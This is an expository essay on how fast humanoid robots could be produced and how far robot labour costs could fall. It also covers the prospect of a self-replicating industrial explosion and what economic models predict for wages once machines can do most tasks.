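Robot production could expand faster or slower than the wartime comparison implies. A machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the wartime examples, so investors might pay for a faster expansion. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, whereas a robot company would have to buy a car plant or make a deal with its owner.

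### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also ask what manufacturers would run out of. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after groundbreaking, and they think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were not a constraint. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Tesla's experience at Fremont fits the conversion estimate. Musk announced the end of the old car lines there early in 2026, and the new line was producing robots by October.

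Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 sites the size of Tesla's Texas factory. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These numbers are modest for the world economy, so the need to build factories would delay the expansion without stopping it.

Parts are a tighter limit. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots could need, but it makes few precision *reducers*. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière use as their standard needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids, and only if no other machine gets any.

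This ceiling can rise. Reducers need a precision of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and suppliers can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output at least to quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times with one. Combining this with the time needed to build factories, they reach lower figures for humanoids than the wartime comparison gave. By the end of 2030, they judge, the world could be making humanoids at these yearly rates:

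- **1.5 to 3 million** is clearly achievable.
- **5 to 10 million** is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule.
- **More than 15 million** would require things to go unusually well, and probably simpler robots.

These estimates assume fairly basic hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The robots best suited to replacing people in fiddly jobs might therefore take the longest to build in large numbers. However, warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has already let robots with simple grippers do some precise tasks.

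The date of the shock matters as much as the growth rate. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and Tesla does not expect to sell Optimus to other companies until about when demand surges in Denain and Rivière's scenario. If the breakthrough came in 2030 instead, manufacturers would also reach these numbers later, though they would probably start from a larger base.

### The cost of a robot's labour

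Goods usually become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, each doubling of the total number produced cuts the cost of the next unit by a roughly constant percentage. The cut was about 20 per cent for solar power, and estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* applies the solar figure to a humanoid that costs $100,000. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $10,000.

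The result depends heavily on the percentage. With cuts of 5 per cent the robot would cost about $60,000, and with cuts of 40 per cent about $600. Todd's starting price is also out of date. Koetsier reports that the average humanoid sold for about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and just under $30,000 a year later. Shipments grew more than fivefold over that time, so the price fell by only about 9 per cent for each doubling of shipments. This is a weak test of the percentage, because the average mixes small show robots with large industrial ones, and price is not the same as cost.

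A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles this to allow for maintenance and adds about 3 cents for electricity. When he wrote, running the AI could have cost as much as $10 an hour, but he expected more efficient algorithms to make this cost negligible within six years. He estimates that the total will eventually be under $1 an hour, and perhaps under 20 cents.

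Robots may not need to become that cheap. At today's price of $130,000, Figure's humanoid would cost about $10 an hour, excluding the AI, on the same assumptions about working life and maintenance. Many workers in rich countries earn more than that. But no humanoid has been shown to work almost continuously for three years, and 易 reports that Musk listed mechanical reliability and working life among the problems Tesla still has to solve. If cost prevents companies from using robots widely, it may be because the machines wear out or need constant help, rather than because of their purchase price.

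Todd is far more optimistic than Denain and Rivière about how many robots could be built. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and a car weighs as much as 19 humanoids. Allowing for losses in the conversion, he estimates that car factories could switch to making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. One reader objected that the flow of materials and the fine assembly would be the real constraints, and that the expansion would take 20 years. Denain and Rivière's data support at least part of this objection. A billion of their standard humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world now makes. Todd acknowledged that some such part might be the bottleneck, and that without car factories the expansion would probably take much longer.

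### How many workers could they replace?

Suppose factories build 10 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for the end of 2030. If each robot covers three eight-hour shifts a day, it does the work of three people, so one year's output replaces about 30 million workers. That is about 0.8 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

Robots built in earlier years would keep working, so if output stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted three years, there would eventually be 30 million robots doing the work of 90 million people, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce. Replacing half the workforce would take 600 million robots, and maintaining that number would mean building 200 million a year. Output would have to double a little over four times to reach that rate. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would get there in early 2034,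 and it would then take a few more years to accumulate 600 million robots.

Assuming that each robot replaces three workers is generous. Many jobs exist only during the day, and a robot that works at a third of human speed replaces only one person even if it runs all day and night. The Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics centre in October with more than 90 robots, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that it cut 39 workers. That is less than half a worker per robot, although some of those robots may do only a small part of anyone's job.

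Even if robots did only a small percentage of the world's work, they could still cause a severe shock in some places, because companies would probably use them first where wages are high. If a country with 100 million workers bought a third of the 10 million robots, those robots could do the work of a tenth of its workforce within a year.

#### Specialised machines

Counting humanoids alone probably understates how fast machines could take over physical work. A pair of arms on a wheeled base doesn't need gear reducers for hips and knees, and a drone that inspects a roof doesn't need arms. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadruped production at the end of 2030 is 8 to 15 million a year, and they consider 300 to 500 million drones a year by then ambitious but physically plausible. Sellers reports that the research firm Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to outperform humanoids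 in busy warehouses for now.

Companies may not adopt robots as quickly as factories can make them. Robotic arms have been on sale for decades, yet output takes about eight years to double. According to ABI Research, most robotics projects fail while companies are installing the robots or expanding their use, and there is a shortage of engineers to do this work. Robots with more capable AI would need less of these engineers' time, so companies could adopt them faster.

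#### Trade restrictions

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, citing national security. Importers can still bring in models the FCC had already approved, and fixed industrial arms are exempt. The robotics industry body IFR says the rule depends on where the robots are made, so it may also affect American companies that manufacture abroad.

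IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that, if the ban lasts, the American market for humanoid robots will be 41 per cent smaller in 2027 than without it, and 58 per cent smaller in 2030. American manufacturers could not easily fill the gap, because they depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earth materials. IDC does not expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

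The rule would do less to slow the spread of robots worldwide, since IDC expects Chinese companies to sell more of them elsewhere, especially in Europe. The rule may also change. *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in October the FCC gave the chip maker Intel a one-year waiver to keep updating and maintaining some of its robots, after the company argued that it needed them and that no American alternative existed. If foreign robots could replace most manual workers, many more companies would have a reason to ask for exemptions.

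## What happens once robots can build more robots?

The production estimates so far assume that people still build the factories and run most of the machines in them. Under full automation, robots would do that work too, and a shortage of workers would no longer hold back production. Robots would build factories that make more robots, and the rapidly compounding growth that could follow is called an *industrial explosion*. Faster growth would give people less time to adapt between the arrival of the first capable robots and an economy that barely needed human labour.

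The speed of growth depends mainly on how many machines each machine can build in a year, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models. If each machine builds one more every year, ten machines become more than 10,000 in ten years. If engineers also improve the machines so that each can build more, growth speeds up. The machines might double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

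Davidson and Hadshar's essay for Forethought describes a network of factories that copies itself as a whole. Some machines make parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself.

### Three stages

In the first of the essay's three stages, AI directs human workers. An AI could watch a builder through a phone camera, suggest a quicker method and reschedule the rest of the site around a late delivery. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would produce twice as much, better-run companies three times as much, and former office workers would double the manual workforce.

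That estimate looks high. The factor of three is the gap between top companies and average ones, and AI may not be able to close it. Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on American factories, where a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the difference between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management. The rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data. Doubling the manual workforce would also achieve less if the new workers had no machines to work with.

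The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots take over the remaining physical work and can build more robots without human labor. Many of these robots might be humanoids at first, because most existing equipment suits human bodies. Owners might have the early robots build more robots before anything else, since that could be their most valuable use.

In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines copy themselves and build other things. Smaller things can copy themselves faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats take about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought considers flies and rats better guides than bacteria because they have brains and can behave in more complicated ways. It therefore puts the shortest doubling time robots could eventually reach at days or weeks. The animals show that rapid copying is physically possible,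 but they don't have to make steel beams or computer chips, as robots would.

Growth could speed up long before nanotechnology, because costs fall as production grows. Across the whole economy, costs halve after roughly three doublings of production, about as fast as for solar power. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same resources can build twice as many, so the next doubling takes half as long. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would grow without limit in under six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. Forethought estimates that energy would limit the number to about 100 trillion robots. If each used as little power as a human body, they would need 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

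### How long would the first doubling take?

Forethought estimates the starting speed in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to control them.

One method of estimating how quickly factories could double compares what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would have matched their existing stock in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly by assuming that very capable AI could make the same machines two to four times as productive. That reduction is a judgement about AI and doesn't come from the manufacturing data. The comparison leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

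The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night might do three times as much, and good direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought gives two reasons why the real doubling time would be longer. First, the $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because manufacturers spread that cost over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to cover its cost in one year, making that part of the robot's price ten times higher. Second, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and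 replacing the human planners and engineers with cheap AI lowers it to about a year. Forethought isn't confident in this result, and at one point the essay gives "a few years" instead.

Binder calculates that a robot could pay for itself in only six weeks. The two calculations compare as follows:

| Assumption | Forethought | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Human pay | $40,000 a year | $30 an hour |
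| Working time | Three times a person's | All 8,760 hours in a year |
| Extra productivity from good direction | Double | None |
| Value of a year's work | $240,000 | About $260,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the robot's cost. If Binder's robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about four and a half months.

A short payback time does not mean the economy can double that quickly. The owner might earn back $30,000 in six weeks but still have to wait for somebody to build the next factory, steel mill and power station. Both calculations also value the robot's work at human wages, but its value would fall as robots became common. Binder's own estimate of the doubling time for the whole economy is about a year.

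### What every industry needs from the others

That estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much ore and electricity smelters use. The US government surveys businesses to compile these tables, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

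A toy economy that makes only steel and machines shows how such tables can yield a growth rate. In a year, one machine can either make four tonnes of steel or turn four tonnes of steel into a new machine. An owner with 100 machines can build the most new ones by splitting them equally. Fifty make 200 tonnes of steel, the other fifty turn it into 50 new machines, and the number of machines grows by 50 per cent. If 90 machines made steel instead, the other ten could build only ten new machines, and most of the steel would go unused.

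This economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is 50 per cent a year. That is the fastest an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything and has its industries in the best proportions. If ten machines wore out each year, the rate would fall to 40 per cent. If people also took 20 new machines a year for their own use, growth would fall to 20 per cent.

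Binder does the same calculation for about 400 American industries, using 2017 tables. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs and delays step by step. The rates below compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
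|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with equipment running its present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Free labour, with factories running around the clock | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers as well | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to people instead of new machines | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The final row depends on how much people choose to consume, which we can't predict from the tables. Binder estimates a doubling time of 20 months if people consumed half of all output. Their consumption would double at the same rate, so people with a claim on the output could become much richer while the machines multiplied.

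Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference to growth. But in the more technical version, if factories kept their present hours, this would lengthen the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. That is still extremely fast for an economy, but the cost of machine labour clearly matters.

In other ways the calculation is conservative, because it assumes production methods designed for human workers. A robot workforce would not need most office buildings, and manufacturers could return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, since labour would be cheap. A 1947 steel mill that employed fifty people might be a better model than a 2017 mill with five people and far more equipment. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to four to eight months. This is less certain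 than the one-year figure, because it relies on rough guesses about how cheaply companies could build equipment that only had to last a few years.

### Why growth would start slowly

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth, because it produces a lot of health care, housing and entertainment and relatively few machine tools. In the toy economy, suppose the owner starts with 90 steel-making machines and ten machine-builders, and neither type can do the other's job. If every new machine is a machine-builder, the number of machines grows by only 10 per cent in the first year, then by 18, 31 and 47 per cent in the next three. Growth approaches its maximum only once there are enough machine-builders to use the steel.

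Binder models the same kind of change in the American economy. Production of machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity output would take about four years to double, then another two to double again, because the industry is already large and is expensive to expand. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate of how fast factories could make humanoids.

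These results assume that consumption never falls below its present level. Even in one of the slower cases, where 30 per cent of income is invested and new buildings and equipment take a year to become useful, energy production doubles within seven years.

Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would bid against everyone else for steel, machinery and builders. Mass unemployment might come only later, and Binder thinks factories might even hire more people while the boom lasted. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could therefore overlook the change in its early years, when there would be the most time to prepare.

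All of this assumes that machines can do the work, and the tables don't show when robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a boiler. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on a discussion forum likewise commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

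Trammell and Korinek report that economic growth has not accelerated so far, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence of a coming surge. They add that this is weak evidence against a sudden change, because theories in which AI speeds up its own development predict very little warning.

### Could automation pay for itself?

These factories also need financing. Part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, so companies that replace workers could shrink the pool of money that pays for automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation would no longer depend on workers' savings. They define *breakaway* as the point at which the savings of people who own machines and AI are enough to maintain existing automation and extend it to new tasks.

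Suppose a country earns 100 a year, of which 60 goes to the owners and 40 to human workers. The owners save 30 per cent of their income, or 18, and the workers save 5 per cent of theirs, or 2. If maintaining and extending automation costs 19, the owners' savings fall 1 short, and the workers' savings have to cover the difference. Now suppose machines take over more tasks and 10 of income moves from workers to owners. The owners then save 21, which is enough to pay for automation without the workers' savings, even though the country is no richer.

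Edhan and Hellman show that an economy can reach this point while people still do many of the tasks. Further automation can strengthen breakaway even if it reduces total output, provided it shifts enough income to the owners. The condition also has to keep holding as automation advances, and it could fail if the remaining tasks are more expensive to automate.

Falling wages slow automation only until breakaway. After that, human workers could become much poorer while there is still enough money for new machines. The argument is purely theoretical. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway, and they assume that companies can sell what they produce.

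### Tasks that stay human

Many economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes this largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks in production. For example, a restaurant with a perfect robot chef but one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can handle.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links" and try to measure their effect. In their model, every task is essential, and doing more of one makes up only partly for doing less of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, expresses how well one task can make up for another. At zero it cannot do so at all, and Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output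 rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

If AI did all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, and this work accounted for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth because the other two-thirds would limit it. If the share were 95 per cent, output would rise about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5 per cent.

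Binder considers almost the same case but reaches a very different number. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. He expects that engineers would probably have automated that task too by then.

The two figures differ partly because 3.6 is based on the amount of work on the remaining tasks staying the same, while Binder's 20 is based on all workers moving to those tasks. How many workers could move would depend on the tasks. Many former office workers could learn to carry materials around a building site in a day, but it takes years to train an electrician. At one doubling a year, a 20-fold expansion would take less than four and a half years.

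Binder also measures something different from what Jones and Tonetti measure. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These tasks matter a great deal to how well people live, but none of them is needed to make steel. Physical production could therefore multiply many times while total income, which includes care and teaching, grew much more slowly. Weak links could stop robots from multiplying only if they were in industry itself, most likely in maintenance or in the wiring jobs that are still so difficult for robots.

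Jones and Tonetti also simulate future American growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model limits growth any longer. So even economists who stress bottlenecks expect explosive growth if machines eventually do everything.

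The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Both simulations also extend trends from the past, when no machine could do most jobs, so neither models what would happen if AGI could operate robots.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that bottlenecks delay the large benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers closer. Because the economy needs all of its essential systems to work, someone who uses AI to break just one, for example by hacking the financial system, could do enormous damage.

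### Who would buy the output?

One reader of Binder's series wondered who would buy a car every other day. If people wanted no more goods, owners would have no reason to build more factories.

People are a long way from having everything they want. Binder estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That alone leaves room for output to double more than three times. But people who had lost their wages might not be able to pay for any of the goods they want.

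Production could also keep growing without consumer spending. In the toy economy, nobody buys anything except steel and machines, and the stock still grows by 50 per cent a year. Real owners would have reason to do the same for a time, because whoever reinvested most would soon outgrow the others. Suppose two countries are the same size and full reinvestment would make each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Companies competing for markets and governments competing for military strength would both be under pressure to reinvest. An industrial explosion could therefore continue while most people had little or no income.

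### Chips and metals

Some readers of the series expected advanced computer chips to be the bottleneck, because the factories that make them are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the equipment, so manufacturers could make up for long delays by expanding the industry early. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that the problem might not show up in his tables because they count chips as part of a larger industry.

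The answer depends partly on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Binder uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. But the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing power as Binder assumes, the same server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, would replace only one or two workers. Chips would then be a serious constraint until engineers made the AI more efficient.

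Metals are less of a problem for the first few doublings. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is scarcer, and mining companies now work ore with about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with 2 per cent in 1900. Doubling all the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly as much new copper as people have ever mined. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is such a small part of the economy that even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly.

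The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times as much as today would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. That may well be true, but a 30-fold increase is almost five doublings. The economy could stop growing well before that point and still have more than enough robots to replace most manual workers.

### Energy and the climate

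Running a billion robots at about one kilowatt each would take less than 6 per cent of the energy the world uses now. The mines, smelters and factories needed to build them would use far more, which is why electricity limits the speed of the transition in Binder's model.

Oil would run short first, since an economy that grew about fourfold by present methods would use up most of what remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, so the limit on burning it is the climate. If fossil fuel use doubled every two years, the world would burn about as much in a decade as it would in 90 years at today's rate. According to Binder, burning coal on the scale that rapid growth would require would be catastrophic for the climate. Extreme heat, failed harvests and rising seas would affect every country, including those with no robots.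 Since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, the damage would also outlast the boom. Rapid growth could therefore lead to a global catastrophe even if everybody received a generous share of the new wealth.

Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could avoid most of that damage. They take more equipment to produce the same energy, so at today's costs they would slow growth, with doubling times closer to two years than one. Better designs might remove this disadvantage. Binder calculates that very light solar panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could generate the energy used to make them in about ten days. The energy system, including the factories that make the panels, could then double in between ten days and a month. Nobody has built such a system, and it needs a type of solar cell not yet produced on a large scale.

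Until cleaner energy can support equally fast growth, owners who want to grow quickly would have a strong reason to burn fossil fuels. In one of Binder's comparisons, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with present energy sources and 0.48 with ordinary solar panels. At those rates, an economy would grow about 32-fold in three years with present sources, but only about fourfold with solar. The real gap would be smaller because neither economy could start at its maximum rate, but a country that chose clean energy could still fall far behind a rival that did not.

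## What happens to wages when machines can do most tasks?

An economy that doubled in size every year or two could pay its workers far more than today, or far less. Economists often approach the question with a *task-based model*, which treats production as a set of tasks and assigns each one to people or to machines. In the version that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, apply to the American labour market, three forces act on workers. Suppose a parcel company buys machines that sort its parcels:

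- **Displacement:** the sorters lose their task, so the company needs fewer people for each parcel.
- **Higher productivity:** delivery becomes cheaper, customers send more parcels, and the company hires more drivers.
- **New tasks:** somebody has to maintain the machines and run the online tracking service.

When machines take over tasks from workers, labour's share of income falls. Higher productivity raises the demand for workers, and new tasks raise both that demand and labour's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement of workers, slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

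New tasks protect workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a new job such as writing instructions for AI consists of planning, writing and judging, all of which people did before. Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines match every underlying human ability, they can also do any new task someone invents. But machines may take longer to get there than it seems, because lists of today's tasks leave out future ones.

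### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

Korinek and Suh's equations show how the forces combine. Suppose a country's machines can do ten times as much work as its people, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If machines can do a share *a* of all tasks, output per worker is

1 / (*a*²/10 + (1 − *a*)²)

and the labour share is that output multiplied by (1 − *a*)². The table measures output and wages in units of what one worker would produce with no machines at all.

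| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 5.1 | 82% | 4.2 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 65% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 38% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

As automation goes from 50 to 70 per cent of tasks, the labour share falls by more than a quarter, but wages rise by about 40 per cent because output doubles as workers concentrate on the tasks that were limiting production. After that, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. At about 91 per cent, people are no longer scarce even in the work that only they can do. Some go back to competing with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. The formulas stop applying at this point, and output per worker stays at 11. Wages therefore collapse before machines can do everything. The fall is steeper if tasks are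 even harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages keep rising until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent.

Automation still seems to be raising wages in rich countries. The American labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the longer-term decline in the share produced about 16 per cent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. It expects a further fall to raise average wages in all twelve countries studied. These estimates assume competitive markets, and if the share fell because a few dominant companies were holding down pay, wages would fall too. Data from decades of gradual automation also can't reliably show how close a country is to the peak, after which more automation would lower wages.

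### Automation against investment

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In reality automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, and this raises the value of the work that only people can do. Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
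| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

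In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, but the model's starting values imply that wages settle at just over a third of their initial level. The recovery in the last scenario requires an endless supply of tasks that machines can't do or that society won't let them do.

These simulations assume that any machine can switch to any automated task, and that a single household does all the work, owns all the capital and chooses how much to save. That household becomes richer even as its wages collapse, whereas a real family with no capital would only lose income. Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions change the results in opposite directions. If a tenth of income goes to things in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, technology can improve so fast that wages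 start rising again.

Other models focus more on who saves. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, finds that smart machines can, under some conditions, leave everyone worse off in the long run. The Journalist's Resource explains that the paper models an economy that produces goods with capital and code. Edhan and Hellman explain that in a related model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, the harm comes from the loss of displaced workers' savings. *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when people save little and readily switch from goods that need human labour to goods that robots can make.

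Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna (2018) model robots alongside ordinary capital and emphasise that people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital. Automation can therefore raise total saving by shifting income towards capital owners. Trammell and Korinek explain that if robots readily replace people, growth speeds up as labour's share of income falls. So while the economy in Benzell and colleagues' model can end up with too little capital, the one in Berg and his co-authors' model may have plenty, most of it owned by people who don't depend on wages.

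Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the residents, wages end up unchanged once there are enough tools and buildings for everyone. If their skills differ, residents gain as a group, although those whose work is most like the newcomers' may lose.

Wages can still fall, because robots compete with people for capital as well as for jobs. An investor who would have bought a van for a plumber might buy a robot instead, leaving the plumber with worse equipment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work goes to the owners of equipment, human productivity has to grow at least half as fast as robots improve to keep wages from falling. If robots improved by 20 per cent a year, human productivity would have to grow by at least 10 per cent a year. Technology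 has raised the productivity of labour in rich countries by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

#### Restrepo's floor under total pay

Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about workers' total pay in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power, including work that requires controlling machines, and that computing power grows without limit. He does not model who saves to pay for it. In his model, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and crafts. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Labour's share of income approaches zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

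To prove this, Restrepo imagines that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce goods exactly as before. If they earned less in the outside economy than they could make in the zone, their labour would be wasted, which would not happen in a competitive market.

However, the proof starts from an economy with no computing resources, where human skill is the only input. Real workers also need land, energy, buildings and tools, and people in the zone would have to outbid robot owners for them. Restrepo's result also guarantees little. In Korinek and Suh's model, which is consistent with it, a worker in the table earns exactly what she would with no machines once machines can do everything, about a fifth of the peak wage. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, acknowledges that the proof would fail if other resources were scarce, but he expects AGI to help expand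 their supply.

### The wage ceiling

If a robot can do a task as fast as a person, employers have no reason to keep paying the person much more than the robot's full cost, which could be very low. A $30,000 robot that works 8,000 hours a year for three years costs $1.25 per hour of work to buy. Todd's allowances for maintenance and electricity would raise that to about $2.50, plus the cost of running the AI. A person paid $2.50 an hour would earn $5,000 in a 2,000-hour working year.

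The ceiling is higher if the robot performs worse than a person. At a third of human speed, the same robot would cost $7.50 for each hour of human work it replaced. A human helper earning $30 an hour for every five robots would add $6 to each robot's hourly cost, or $18 for each hour of human work replaced at that slow speed. Today's robots are often slow and need human help, so many workers in rich countries are still cheaper.

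Employers also have to pay what a robot's owner charges, which may be far more than the robot costs to make. While robots are scarce, owners can charge almost as much as a human worker would. Korinek and Suh find that computing power likewise earns very high returns until there is enough to replace everyone in the newly automated tasks. Even with more robots available, an investor who could double her money in a year elsewhere would want a $30,000 robot to bring in $40,000 a year: $30,000 in profit and $10,000 towards a replacement. That is $5 an hour before running costs. The ceiling on wages would therefore fall over several years as factories built more robots.

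How much workers could buy with such a wage depends on prices. Robots would make many goods cheaper, but Korinek (2024) suggests in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that housing, energy and food might become more expensive relative to wages, because land and raw materials are limited.

The ceiling on wages could fall below the cost of living. As Korinek explains, land was the scarce resource before industrialisation, and most people earned barely enough to survive. Industry then made labour scarce, and average pay in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. If robots could do any work, labour would no longer be scarce.

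### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything is less bad at some things than others, and both sides can gain if she specialises in those. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee any particular wage.

Suppose a robot that rents for $2.50 an hour can clean 10 rooms or cook 20 meals in that time. Competition pushes the price down to 25 cents for a room and 12.5 cents for a meal. A person can clean four rooms or cook four meals in an hour, so she earns $1 by cleaning or 50 cents by cooking. Her comparative advantage is in cleaning, and she can find work there, but $1 an hour may not cover her rent. If robots then learn to clean 40 rooms an hour, the price of a room drops to about 6 cents. She can still find work by switching to cooking,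 where she now has a comparative advantage, but her pay falls by half to 50 cents an hour.

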